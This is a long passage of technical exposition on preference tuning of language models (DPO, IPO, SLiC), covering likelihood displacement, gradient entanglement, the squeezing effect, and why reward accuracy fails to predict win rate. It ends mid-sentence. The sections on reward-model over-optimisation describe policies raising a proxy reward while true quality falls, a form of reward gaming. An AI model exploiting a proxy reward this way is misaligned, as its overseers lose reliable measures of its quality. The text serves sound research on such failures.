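Even a model that correctly ranks two stored answers may not be good at writing answers itself. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared offline and online training with the same IPO loss. Offline training used a fixed set of preference pairs. In online training, the policy kept generating new pairs, which were labelled by a preference model trained on the same fixed set. The policies had 770 million parameters, and the researchers used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human raters throughout.

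The online policies wrote better answers than the offline ones. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, they generally had higher win rates, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. But they were worse at classifying the stored pairs, with a reward accuracy just below 50 per cent, compared with 60 to 70 per cent for the offline policies. Tang and colleagues estimated each accuracy from 256 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points, so the online policies may have done no worse than chance.

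The study tested whether offline training lags because its policies are poor classifiers. Separate preference models of the same size did classify more accurately than the policies, which supported part of that idea. But accuracy and win rate had little correlation among the offline checkpoints, so there was little reason to expect that a policy that classified better would also generate better responses.

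Each time an online policy improves on the current batch of pairs, the next batch comes from a slightly different policy. Because it never trains on a fixed set, its accuracy on old pairs has no particular reason to rise. A developer who runs online DPO or IPO therefore doesn't need to worry about flat reward accuracy on an old validation set, and it isn't evidence that learning to classify damages a model's writing.

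A model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them, as an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles shows. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding one can be very hard, even though checking a proposed route is easy. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained Pythia-1B on pairs in which the chosen answer was a valid cycle and the rejected one was not. The implicit reward was higher for the valid cycle in every training pair and in 99.3 per cent of test pairs. When asked to write a cycle, the same model produced no correct ones, even for the graphs it had trained on.

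Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can give every correct answer an implicit reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of no more than exp(δ/β). For a δ of 1 and a β of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A model that started with a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct answer would then have a chance of at most one in 45 million. A developer who saw perfect accuracy on every possible pair could therefore conclude only that correct answers had become more likely than they were before training.

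Most prompts are easier than that, and an SFT model can usually write a decent answer some of the time. On ordinary chat data the two skills diverge less, as Chittepu and colleagues found when they tried to improve on DPO. Their method uses an extra label to mark which of two preferences is stronger, and requires the stronger pair to have a larger margin than the weaker one. They built the training set in two ways. One used every original pair equally often as the stronger member of a comparison, and the other drew comparisons at random, so strong preferences appeared more often. They also tried simpler variants that put a margin or a weight into the loss.

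| Llama-3.2-3B trained with | Reward accuracy on test pairs | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | (baseline) |
| A fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| The score difference as a weight | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| The score difference as a margin | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Compared preferences, equal representation | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, drawn at random | 71.1% | 62.4% |

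The model with by far the highest accuracy ranks third on win rate, while the model with the highest win rate has the lowest accuracy, though only slightly, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have picked the wrong model. Chittepu and colleagues explain that equal representation trained the model to get weak preferences right at the expense of strong ones. Accuracy gives a near tie the same weight as a pair with one plainly bad answer, so it can improve even when the model gets more strong preferences wrong.

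Both models beat plain DPO, so the trade-off is between two improvements. The win rates come from a reward model that had itself trained on UltraFeedback and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69 per cent of 512 prompts. Still, the same pattern appeared in a smaller experiment with labels from GPT-4.1-mini. The variant with the highest accuracy, 64.0 per cent, beat plain DPO 50.7 per cent of the time, while the variant that used randomly drawn comparisons had an accuracy of 63.0 per cent and beat plain DPO 62.2 per cent of the time.

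High accuracy on stored answers also may not carry over to reworded ones. Razin and colleagues compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models built from the same language models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and trained on the same pairs. Implicit rewards were less accurate on paraphrased or translated answers, though they did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. They did worse on reworded answers because an implicit reward depends on the specific tokens in an answer. Raising the probability of one sentence may not raise the probability of another with the same meaning, and can even lower it. Training on the stored answers may therefore do little to improve the answers a model writes in its own words.

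*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) finds a similar weakness. Zhou and Li had language models write four answers to each question in different styles, then wrote prompts that each called for one of the styles. Using its implicit reward, the DPO-tuned chat model Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO picked the fitting answer in 55.4 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. An explicit reward model built on the same base did so in 62.7 per cent. The benchmark tests sensitivity to style with machine-written text, so it does not show whether the DPO model writes well. It does suggest that a general ability to recognise the preferred answer was a small part of what preference tuning taught that model.

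### A near-perfect log and no change in behaviour

The clearest case is in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026), which describes the tuning of a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing. The SFT model complied with harmful requests, and the developers' only goal was to make it refuse them. They tried DPO three times, twice on the first generation of the model and once on the second.

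The first attempt was off-policy, meaning that none of the answers came from the model itself. The preference pairs came from the harmful part of an existing Portuguese dataset. Menezes and colleagues report that the model over-optimised and did not improve.

For the second attempt, they switched to on-policy data, the usual remedy. The rejected answers were the model's own compliant replies, the chosen answers were good refusals, and beta was 0.1. A cautious first round of 24 steps had little effect, with a margin of about 0.006 and a reward accuracy of 56 per cent. When they doubled the learning rate and trained for 153 steps, the margin reached 1.03 and the accuracy about 100 per cent. However, the model refused none of 16 harmful requests that it had not trained on. It also seems to have refused none of four training prompts, although the wording of that result is ambiguous.

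The third attempt, on the second-generation model, used third-party data, including about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful answers, but did not make the model safer.

The second attempt failed to change the model but did not make it worse. Menezes and colleagues report that the model's free generation stayed the same, so a judge comparing it with the reference model would have seen little difference, and the win rate would have been about 50 per cent. Sixteen prompts is also a small sample. A model that refused nearly one harmful request in five could, with bad luck, refuse none of 16.

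The log records a real change. The chosen answers had an average implicit reward of 0.85, which at a beta of 0.1 means that a typical refusal in the dataset had become about 5,000 times more probable. The rejected answers had fallen to about a sixth of their former probability. But if a refusal is 50 tokens long and the gain is spread evenly over it, each token becomes only about 19 per cent more probable. If the first word of a refusal had a probability of 1 per cent before training, it would now have 1.2 per cent, and the model would still open its answers as it did before.

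Menezes and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the metrics compare two complete texts, whereas in free generation the first token largely determines whether the model refuses. They argue that when a model strongly tends to comply and the dataset is small, DPO can fit its pairs perfectly without changing the model's behaviour. Theorem 4.1 allows for a similar outcome, since a margin of 1.03 at this beta corrects the ranking only where the reference model favoured the compliant answer by 10.3 or less.

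The model could learn to refuse. In the second generation, Menezes and colleagues returned to supervised fine-tuning, using refusals as the text to imitate and mixing in helpful answers and general data. The resulting model refused 97.2 per cent of 218 harmful requests it had not seen in training.

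## How probability can leave both the preferred and the rejected answer

In the Portuguese refusal experiment, training made the chosen answers more probable without changing the model's behaviour. In many DPO runs, however, the chosen answers become less probable while the loss falls and the margin grows. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they define it as training that lowers both the loss on a set of preference pairs and the average log-probability of the chosen answers.

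This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. In the one-pair example, those changes were −10 for the chosen answer and −13 for the rejected one. Changes of +5 and +2, or of −100 and −103, would give the same margin and the same loss.

The chosen answer in that example became about 22,000 times less probable. Since probabilities sum to one, other answers gained whatever the two stored answers lost, but that amount is tiny because the two together started with a probability of only about 10⁻⁵⁰. The change is much larger for single tokens. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens long, a fall of 10 in its log-probability takes the typical probability of its tokens from about 0.30 to 0.27, and other tokens at each position gain those 3 percentage points. The model uses these token probabilities whenever it writes in a similar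 context, so its new answers can change even though it would never have written the stored one word for word.

### Answers that share tokens

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain the joint fall by following a single training step. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise that log-probability fastest. A DPO step moves the parameters along the chosen answer's gradient, g_c, and against the rejected answer's, g_r. For a small step,

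change in log π(chosen) ≈ C × (‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r),

change in log π(rejected) ≈ C × (g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖²),

where C is a positive number that combines the learning rate, beta and the pair's weight. The inner product g_c·g_r is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. It appears in both lines, so neither answer moves independently of the other. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

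Subtracting the second line from the first gives C × ‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative, so the margin grows whenever g_c and g_r differ. The probabilities of the two answers can still move in three ways, shown here with invented numbers in units of C.

| Squared length of g_c | Squared length of g_r | Inner product | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 |
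| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer had the larger gradient, which makes it more likely that both answers lose probability. On Reddit summaries, the log-probabilities of both answers fell in a run with Llama-3 8B and rose in a run with Mistral 7B. A rise in both is a problem for a developer whose main aim was to stop the model from giving the rejected answers.

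The inner product tends to be large when two answers use the same tokens in similar contexts. Suppose the chosen answer is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected one is identical except that it has "negative" instead of "positive". Before that word, the contexts are identical, so the upward and downward pushes cancel. Then "positive" gains probability and "negative" loses it, as intended. For each later token, DPO raises its probability in the chosen context and lowers it in the rejected one, pushing harder where the token is less probable. If "sentiment" has a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.8 after "negative", the upward push is proportional to 0.1 and the downward push to 0.2. The two contexts are so similar that each push affects both, so the probability of "sentiment" falls in both.

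Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model, assuming that the shared tokens are at least as probable in the chosen answer as in the rejected one. The chosen answer loses a little probability at every token after the point where the two answers differ, so its total probability falls more when the shared ending is longer.

They tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements, with three formats for the answers. The chosen answer's log-probability rose when the answer was a single word. It fell when the word "sentiment" followed, and fell further when the answer ended "based on my judgement". But in the two longer formats, the inner products they measured were too small to meet their own condition for the chosen log-probability to fall. They suggest that the one-step approximation may be too loose. The experiment therefore gives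 better support to the idea that shared endings lower the chosen answer's probability than to the exact formula.

### Answers that mean nearly the same

Yuan and colleagues also prove that when each answer is a single token, the chosen answer's probability rises. Razin and colleagues saw it fall in real models. The results differ because of an assumption in the proof.

At each position, a language model computes a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, from the text so far. Each token in the vocabulary also has a list of numbers, its unembedding. The inner product of the two lists is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Yuan and colleagues' proof holds the hidden embedding fixed and starts from a model that spreads its probability evenly over a set of tokens. In actual training, DPO also moves the hidden embedding, in the direction of the chosen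 token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

If two tokens have similar meanings, subtracting one's unembedding from the other's cancels most of what they share, and the difference can point toward an unwanted token. For example, suppose the unembeddings are (2, 0) for "No", (2, 2) for "Never" and (−2, −1) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction (0, −2). Each step of (0, −2) lowers the logit of "Never" by 4, leaves the logit of "No" unchanged and raises the logit of "Yes" by 2. Once "Never" has become rare, the probability that "Yes" gains comes from "No".

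Razin and colleagues produced this result with actual models. Their prompts contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed. They gave each model a round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the preferred token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
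|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

The last row shows the largest fall of the four, but it does no harm because the probability went to another spelling of the same answer. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse answers, as in the other three rows. A log of the chosen answer's probability doesn't show which kind has occurred. Earlier researchers had blamed limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or the initial fine-tuning. These experiments show that displacement can occur without any of them, including in models that had skipped the fine-tuning.

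For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. It is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES = (sum of the chosen answer's hidden embeddings) · (sum of the rejected answer's) − ‖sum of the chosen answer's‖².

A higher score means the two answers are more similar and, according to the theory, that the chosen answer's probability will fall further. To test this, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took five groups of 512 pairs from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each group. The higher a group's score, the further the probability of its chosen answers fell, and in the low-scoring groups that probability rose. They found similar results on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

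An earlier paper had proposed the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other as the warning sign for displacement, but on ordinary chat data this number barely predicted which pairs would cause it. The model's internal representation of the answers is a much better predictor. Shared wording may still explain displacement in Yuan and colleagues' artificial sentences.

### A model trained to refuse that refuses less

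Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse harmful requests more often. For each request, the model wrote two answers, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. The researchers ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. Both models were already fairly cautious, so for more than 70 per cent of the requests both answers were refusals.

DPO lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT on the training requests from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The rates dropped similarly on test requests. Training the models to prefer one refusal to another moved probability away from refusals in general, much as training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes". Pairs of two non-refusals also contributed, since training on those alone lowered the refusal rate too.

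When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose instead. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but keeping more brought the harm back. Training on human-labelled answers from a range of other models also avoided the problem. In the Portuguese experiment, every pair contained a refusal and a compliant reply, and the chosen refusals gained probability. The contrast between the two experiments fits this account, though they differ in many other ways.

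### Pushing down an improbable answer

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer an explanation that starts from the softmax function and the downward push on the rejected answer. It doesn't require the two answers to be similar.

A gradient step that makes one token less probable lowers that token's logit. It also raises the logits of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the logit of the most probable of these rises the most. Here is one such step with four tokens and a step size of 1.

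| | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 |
| Second token | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 |
| Third token | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 |
| Token pushed down | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The token pushed down started with a probability of only 1%, yet the most probable token gained 10 percentage points. Nearly all of that gain came from the two tokens in the middle, which the step did not target. If the third token belonged to a good answer, that answer lost more than a third of its probability. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the token pushed down always falls and that the most probable of the others always rises. The tokens in between tend to lose more when the token pushed down was already improbable.

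DPO also pushes the chosen answer up. Where the two answers have different next tokens after the same context, the side effects of the two pushes cancel because the adjustments proportional to probability are equal and opposite, and only the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens change. After the answers diverge, their contexts differ, so at most positions in the rejected answer nothing balances the downward push.

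Off-policy data should make the effect worse. A rejected answer written by another model is often improbable under the policy, and lowering its probability further squeezes probability towards whatever the policy was already most likely to generate. Ren and Sutherland tracked many variants of the stored answers during DPO and found that none became more probable. They suggest that squeezing could explain why some tuned models repeat phrases.

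Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), supervised fine-tuning raised the probability of correct code, while DPO lowered the probability of every sampled answer the researchers tracked. Rejected answers and their close variants fell most. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Luo, Deng and colleagues also tracked the model's most confident answer, using GPT-2 on answers to web questions and Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries. They attribute the rise in that answer's probability to the curvature of the loss, because a downward push enlarges errors fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

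It is debatable how much of this DPO itself causes. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already handles well but that still produce a large, noisy gradient. On that view, preference optimisation is sound, and the solution is to control how strongly training pushes down the probability of rejected answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples new answers at every iteration, and proposes a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

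On-policy data does not fully prevent displacement either. The models in the refusal experiment were trained on pairs they had generated themselves and still refused less often, while training on answers from other models did no harm. In that experiment, whether the two answers in a pair were distinct mattered more than which model wrote them.

### Policies with the same loss

During training, these mechanisms move probability onto answers outside the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues show in their 2024 study of over-optimisation that the loss may do nothing to move it back.

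The three-answer example made a similar point for a single label, where the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. Rafailov and colleagues' smallest case does have a minimum. A prompt has three possible answers, y1, y2 and y3. The dataset contains two contradictory labels, one that prefers y1 to y2 and one that prefers y2 to y1. Whatever margin the policy gives the first pair, it gives the second pair the negative of it, so the average loss is

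½ × [−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)].

This is lowest at m = 0, where it equals 0.693. If the reference model gives y1 and y2 the same probability, every policy that does likewise reaches the minimum. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) is one of these and (0, 0, 1) is another, although the second puts all its probability on an answer that nobody has ever compared with anything. (Strictly, the logarithm of zero is undefined, so one should read the second policy as a limit. A policy of (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) has exactly the minimum loss.)

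The general proof follows the same lines. It depends on whether the log-probabilities of the stored answers can change so that every recorded difference stays the same but at least one of those answers becomes less probable. If so, the leftover probability goes to answers outside the dataset, and infinitely many policies share the lowest loss while putting weight on these unseen answers.

A proof about minima doesn't show that training will end up at a bad one, so Rafailov and colleagues also ran a toy experiment. They built a small tree in which each path is a series of choices among three actions, as a text is a series of tokens. The dataset held one preference between two paths. They first trained a small recurrent network to imitate the preferred path, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC. With all three methods, both paths in the dataset became less probable during training, and some paths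 outside it gained substantial probability. The experiment is far simpler than training a language model, but it shows that the problem isn't limited to large models or to DPO's loss.

### When the fall is harmless

There is a good argument that a falling chosen probability is normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers before preference tuning begins. The chosen answers then resemble samples from the reference model, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that, in this case,

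average of log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The right-hand side is the negative of a KL divergence, averaged over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's. The average is therefore zero before training, and any change to the policy, good or bad, makes it negative.

Their measurements partly support this. As the chosen answers became less probable, the win rate first rose, then began to fall once their probability had dropped far enough. They conclude that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even necessary for improvement. "Necessary" is a bit strong, because the argument depends on how closely the chosen answers resemble the reference model's own, and DPO can raise the chosen probability, as it did in Razin and colleagues' groups with low CHES scores. Razin and colleagues agree that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following,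 given how well DPO has worked there.

A rise or fall in the preferred answer's probability doesn't always show whether a model has improved. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this on Cohere's Command R models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, the larger of which is big for this literature. They trained with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss like SLiC's, at six settings each. They then used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models, and converted the difference in scores into a probability of winning.

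Win probability tended to be highest in models that gave the chosen answers a middling probability, not in those that gave them the highest. For DPO and IPO, a very wide gap in probability between chosen and rejected answers was associated with worse output, especially after 1,000 steps. When Shi and colleagues fitted win probability to the chosen answers' log-likelihood, a quadratic curve had a typical error 24 per cent lower than a straight line's for the smaller model and 26 per cent lower for the larger one. A quadratic can never fit worse than a line, but with so many checkpoints the extra parameter alone would not usually reduce the error that much. The scores all come from one proprietary reward model, which might have its own biases.

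The best probability for the chosen answers also depends on the task. Models that gave those answers a higher probability did better on two sets of factual questions, while models in which that probability fell somewhat wrote more varied text. Shi and colleagues think this variety explains the early gains in win probability.

They also identify two signs that the fall has gone too far, both computable from the model's next-token probabilities. One is the entropy of the ten most probable tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability among them. In the DPO and IPO runs, this entropy rose at first and later began to fall, often at about the point where win probability also began to fall. The other is the total probability of those ten tokens. In the hinge-loss runs, the entropy kept rising but this total shrank, so the model more often sampled tokens from further down the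 list. This can produce odd results, such as an answer that switches language partway through.

### Holding up the chosen probability

Several methods try to stop the fall directly. DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen answer is less probable than it was under the reference model, and otherwise behaves like DPO. In the one-pair example, the chosen answer's log-probability has dropped by 10. With a penalty of 0.1 for each unit lost, the margin of 0.3 becomes −0.7 and the loss becomes 1.10, which is above its starting value of 0.693, whereas under DPO the loss had fallen below that value.

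Another common fix adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answers. In Yuan and colleagues' runs on Reddit summaries with Mistral 7B, DPO-Positive and three methods with such a term all raised the log-probability of the chosen answers, while plain DPO lowered it. That comparison covers log-probabilities, not the quality of the summaries.

The evidence on whether adding the fine-tuning loss improves answers is mixed. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised the refusal rate further. Shi and colleagues added the same loss to DPO with several weights. When it hardly changed the probability of the chosen answers, it hardly changed win probability either. When it raised the probability of the chosen answers, the models could still overshoot the best level, so the loss controls likelihood but does not guarantee better answers.

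In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose multiplying the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor below 1, which weakens the incentive to make that answer less probable. With a factor of 0.5, the margin in the one-pair example would be −1.0 + 0.65 = −0.35, so the policy could no longer lower the loss by making both answers less probable. Yang and colleagues prove that when the two answers' gradients overlap, the factor makes the chosen answer more probable than under DPO, but usually reduces the reward margin. The gradients overlapped in this way for 71.4 per cent of the UltraFeedback test pairs they checked. When they tried a factor of 1.05 instead, the model soon produced unreadable text.

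Two models were trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. GPT-4o marked their answers out of 10.

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, factor 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, factor 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, factor 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, factor rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

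Seven of the 16 tested versions of DPO-Shift beat DPO with Llama, and three did with Qwen. Picking the best of the 16 after seeing the scores makes the method look better than it is. Low factors, which keep the preferred answer's probability highest, gave some of the worst scores.

Yang and colleagues also measured perplexity on the chosen answers, which is low when a model gives each of their tokens a high probability. It was 4.5 for DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.95 and 19.0 for DPO, so the chosen tokens were typically about four times as probable under DPO-Shift. Yet DPO-Shift with that factor did no better than DPO on MT-Bench with either model, so the higher probability of the chosen answers had no visible benefit for the answers the models wrote.

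DPO-Shift consistently beat DPO in direct comparisons when the factor was close to 1. But the prompt for the judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model, included the dataset's reference answer and instructions to consider how close each reply came to it. That test favors a method designed to keep the chosen answers probable, so the result is weak evidence that DPO-Shift's answers are better in general.

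More recent fixes act on the downward push on the rejected answer. *MaPPO* (2025) softens it using prior knowledge about the answers. Luo and colleagues compute each gradient with the parameters of the model's output layer slightly shifted, which adds almost no training overhead. In their tests, this raised the probability of the chosen answers, slowed the fall of the rejected ones and stopped the probability of the model's most confident answer from growing. They also report that it improved on DPO across several benchmarks with Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT.

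## How output quality rises and then falls during training

Moving probability onto answers outside the dataset can improve a model's writing at first and damage it later. In many preference-tuning runs, the win rate rises, peaks and then falls while the loss and the reward accuracy keep improving. Of two checkpoints taken after the peak, the later one therefore scores better in training and worse in head-to-head comparisons. Researchers first charted this curve in RLHF, before DPO existed.

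### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as true quality. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, optimised policies against these proxies, and compared each policy's proxy and gold rewards. As a policy moved further from its starting point, its gold reward rose and then fell, while its proxy reward kept rising.

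*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation strictly, as the range where true reward falls while proxy reward rises. It treats this as an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL.

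KL is the KL divergence of the policy from the initial model, and R is the gain over that model. The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and on how much data it trained on. (The published formula calls them α and β, but this β has nothing to do with DPO's beta.)

The peak is where the slope is zero. Differentiating gives a − b log d − b = 0, so

d = exp(a/b − 1).

The gain returns to zero when log d = a/b, which is at e times the peak's d and therefore at e², or about 7.4, times its KL divergence. That ratio is the same whatever a and b are. If a/b is 2, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and the gain has gone by about 55. At the peak, a typical answer from such a policy is some 1,600 times more probable than it was under the initial model. With a = 2 and b = 1, the curve looks like this:

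| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain R(d) | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 74% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.61 | 96% |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 100% |
| 16 | 4 | 2.45 | 90% |
| 36 | 6 | 1.25 | 46% |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 | 0% |

Output quality rises most early in training and changes little around its peak. A policy's KL divergence from the initial model can grow from 4 nats to 16 while the policy loses only a few per cent of its gain, which would be hard to detect in a noisy win rate. The policy is usually well past its peak by the time the decline is obvious.

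In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty let policies reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but did not measurably improve gold reward at that divergence. A penalty can still stop a policy from moving too far from the initial model. Larger policies started out better and gained less from optimisation, but their gold reward peaked at about the same KL divergence as that of smaller policies.

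### The same hump without a reward model

In RLHF, the policy keeps producing answers unlike those the reward model trained on, and some of them get higher scores than they deserve. The reward model may also have learned accidental patterns in its data. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO has this problem too, even though it has no separate reward model and generates no answers during training.

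The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a dataset of Reddit post summaries, then trained them on about 92,000 pairs of summaries from the same dataset. They trained each size with three objectives (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of beta, for a total of 63 runs, each making one pass through the data (one epoch). To measure win rates, they had the models summarise 256 held-out posts at a temperature of 1, then used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each summary with the one in the dataset. The two summaries were presented in random order.

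For all three objectives, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. A lower beta lets the policy move further from the reference model, and past a certain point, moving further made the summaries worse. The same pattern appeared within single runs. Most of the loosely constrained runs did best within the first 25 per cent of the epoch and then got worse as their KL divergence grew.

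A quarter of that epoch is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 steps at a batch size of 128. The learning rate warms up over the first 150 steps, so these runs had trained at the full rate for only about 30 steps by then. But each run had only a few checkpoints, so the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later.

Each win rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so a small dip in one run could be noise. But the decline recurs across model sizes, objectives and values of beta, and DPO and SLiC runs with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data showed a similar trend. Penalizing answer length did not remove the decline.

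The 1-billion-parameter model did worst, reaching a much higher KL divergence than the larger models at the same beta and beginning to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less. DPO and SLiC behaved much alike, while IPO ended at lower KL divergences and was less prone to decline in quality. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation.

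Rafailov and colleagues also fitted the curve from RLHF to their results, using the win rate instead of the gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but they aren't evidence for the logarithmic formula in particular.

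### Why a low beta makes matters worse

Since many policies can share the lowest DPO loss, a run may drift towards a bad one. Rafailov and colleagues also suggest a reason why loosely constrained runs drift further. They treat writing as a series of choices, in which the value of a half-finished answer depends on the estimated values of its possible continuations. In this picture, the value is

V = β log( average over continuations of exp(value / β) ),

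where the average weights each continuation by its probability under the reference model.

Suppose two equally likely continuations have estimated values of 1 and 0. V is close to their average, 0.5, when beta is very large, but rises to 0.62 at a beta of 1 and 0.93 at a beta of 0.1. A low beta therefore makes V depend almost entirely on the continuation with the higher estimate. If that estimate is too high and the dataset never covers the continuation, nearly all of the error carries back to the estimated value of the earlier choice. Reinforcement learning researchers know this problem well from training on fixed datasets. Applying it to DPO reinterprets the mathematics, and the win-rate experiments don't test this explanation separately.

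### Why the correlation disappears

The rise and fall in output quality helps explain why neither the loss nor the reward accuracy predicted the win rate in these experiments. Rafailov and colleagues computed both metrics on held-out pairs, so the poor prediction did not come from measuring them on training pairs.

The metrics and the win rate can be related at some stages of training even when the correlation between them is near zero. Suppose five checkpoints have losses of 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, and win rates of 40, 50, 54, 50 and 40 per cent. The correlation is exactly zero, although a lower loss goes with better answers up to the third checkpoint and with worse ones after it. Any metric that improves steadily while the win rate rises and then falls will look uninformative if checkpoints from before and after the peak are pooled.

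Pooling runs with different betas also makes their losses harder to compare, because the scale of the loss depends on beta, but reward accuracy predicted the win rate no better. Whichever explanation applies, a developer can't tell from a loss of 0.50, as in the invented run, whether the model's output is still improving or already getting worse.

### A falling test loss and a falling win rate

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue dataset for one epoch. At various checkpoints, they compared ranking accuracy with the win rate on 500 prompts, using GPT-4 as the judge. At first both rose. As the model's weights moved further from their starting values, the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on test pairs kept falling.

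This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones.

| | Ordinary overfitting | Chen and colleagues' run after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on training pairs | Falls | Falls |
| Loss on test pairs | Rises | Falls |
| Win rate on training prompts | Need not fall | Falls |

The 500 prompts used for the last row came from the training set. The model was getting worse at answering prompts it had already seen, even as it got better at classifying pairs it had not seen. It did not write better answers as it improved at scoring stored ones.

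Validation loss does not show this decline because validation pairs are also stored answers, usually from the same sources as the training pairs. It can show that a model has memorised its dataset, but it is a poor measure of the answers the policy now writes, and probably a worse one as the policy moves away from the kind of text in the dataset. In this run, a developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest test loss would have kept one from after the peak in output quality. Ordinary overfitting can still occur later, as it did when Chen and colleagues trained for five epochs.

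In a second experiment, they varied the influence of the reference model directly. In the notation used earlier for ranking accuracy, c is the reference model's log-probability lead for the rejected answer, and they changed the margin to

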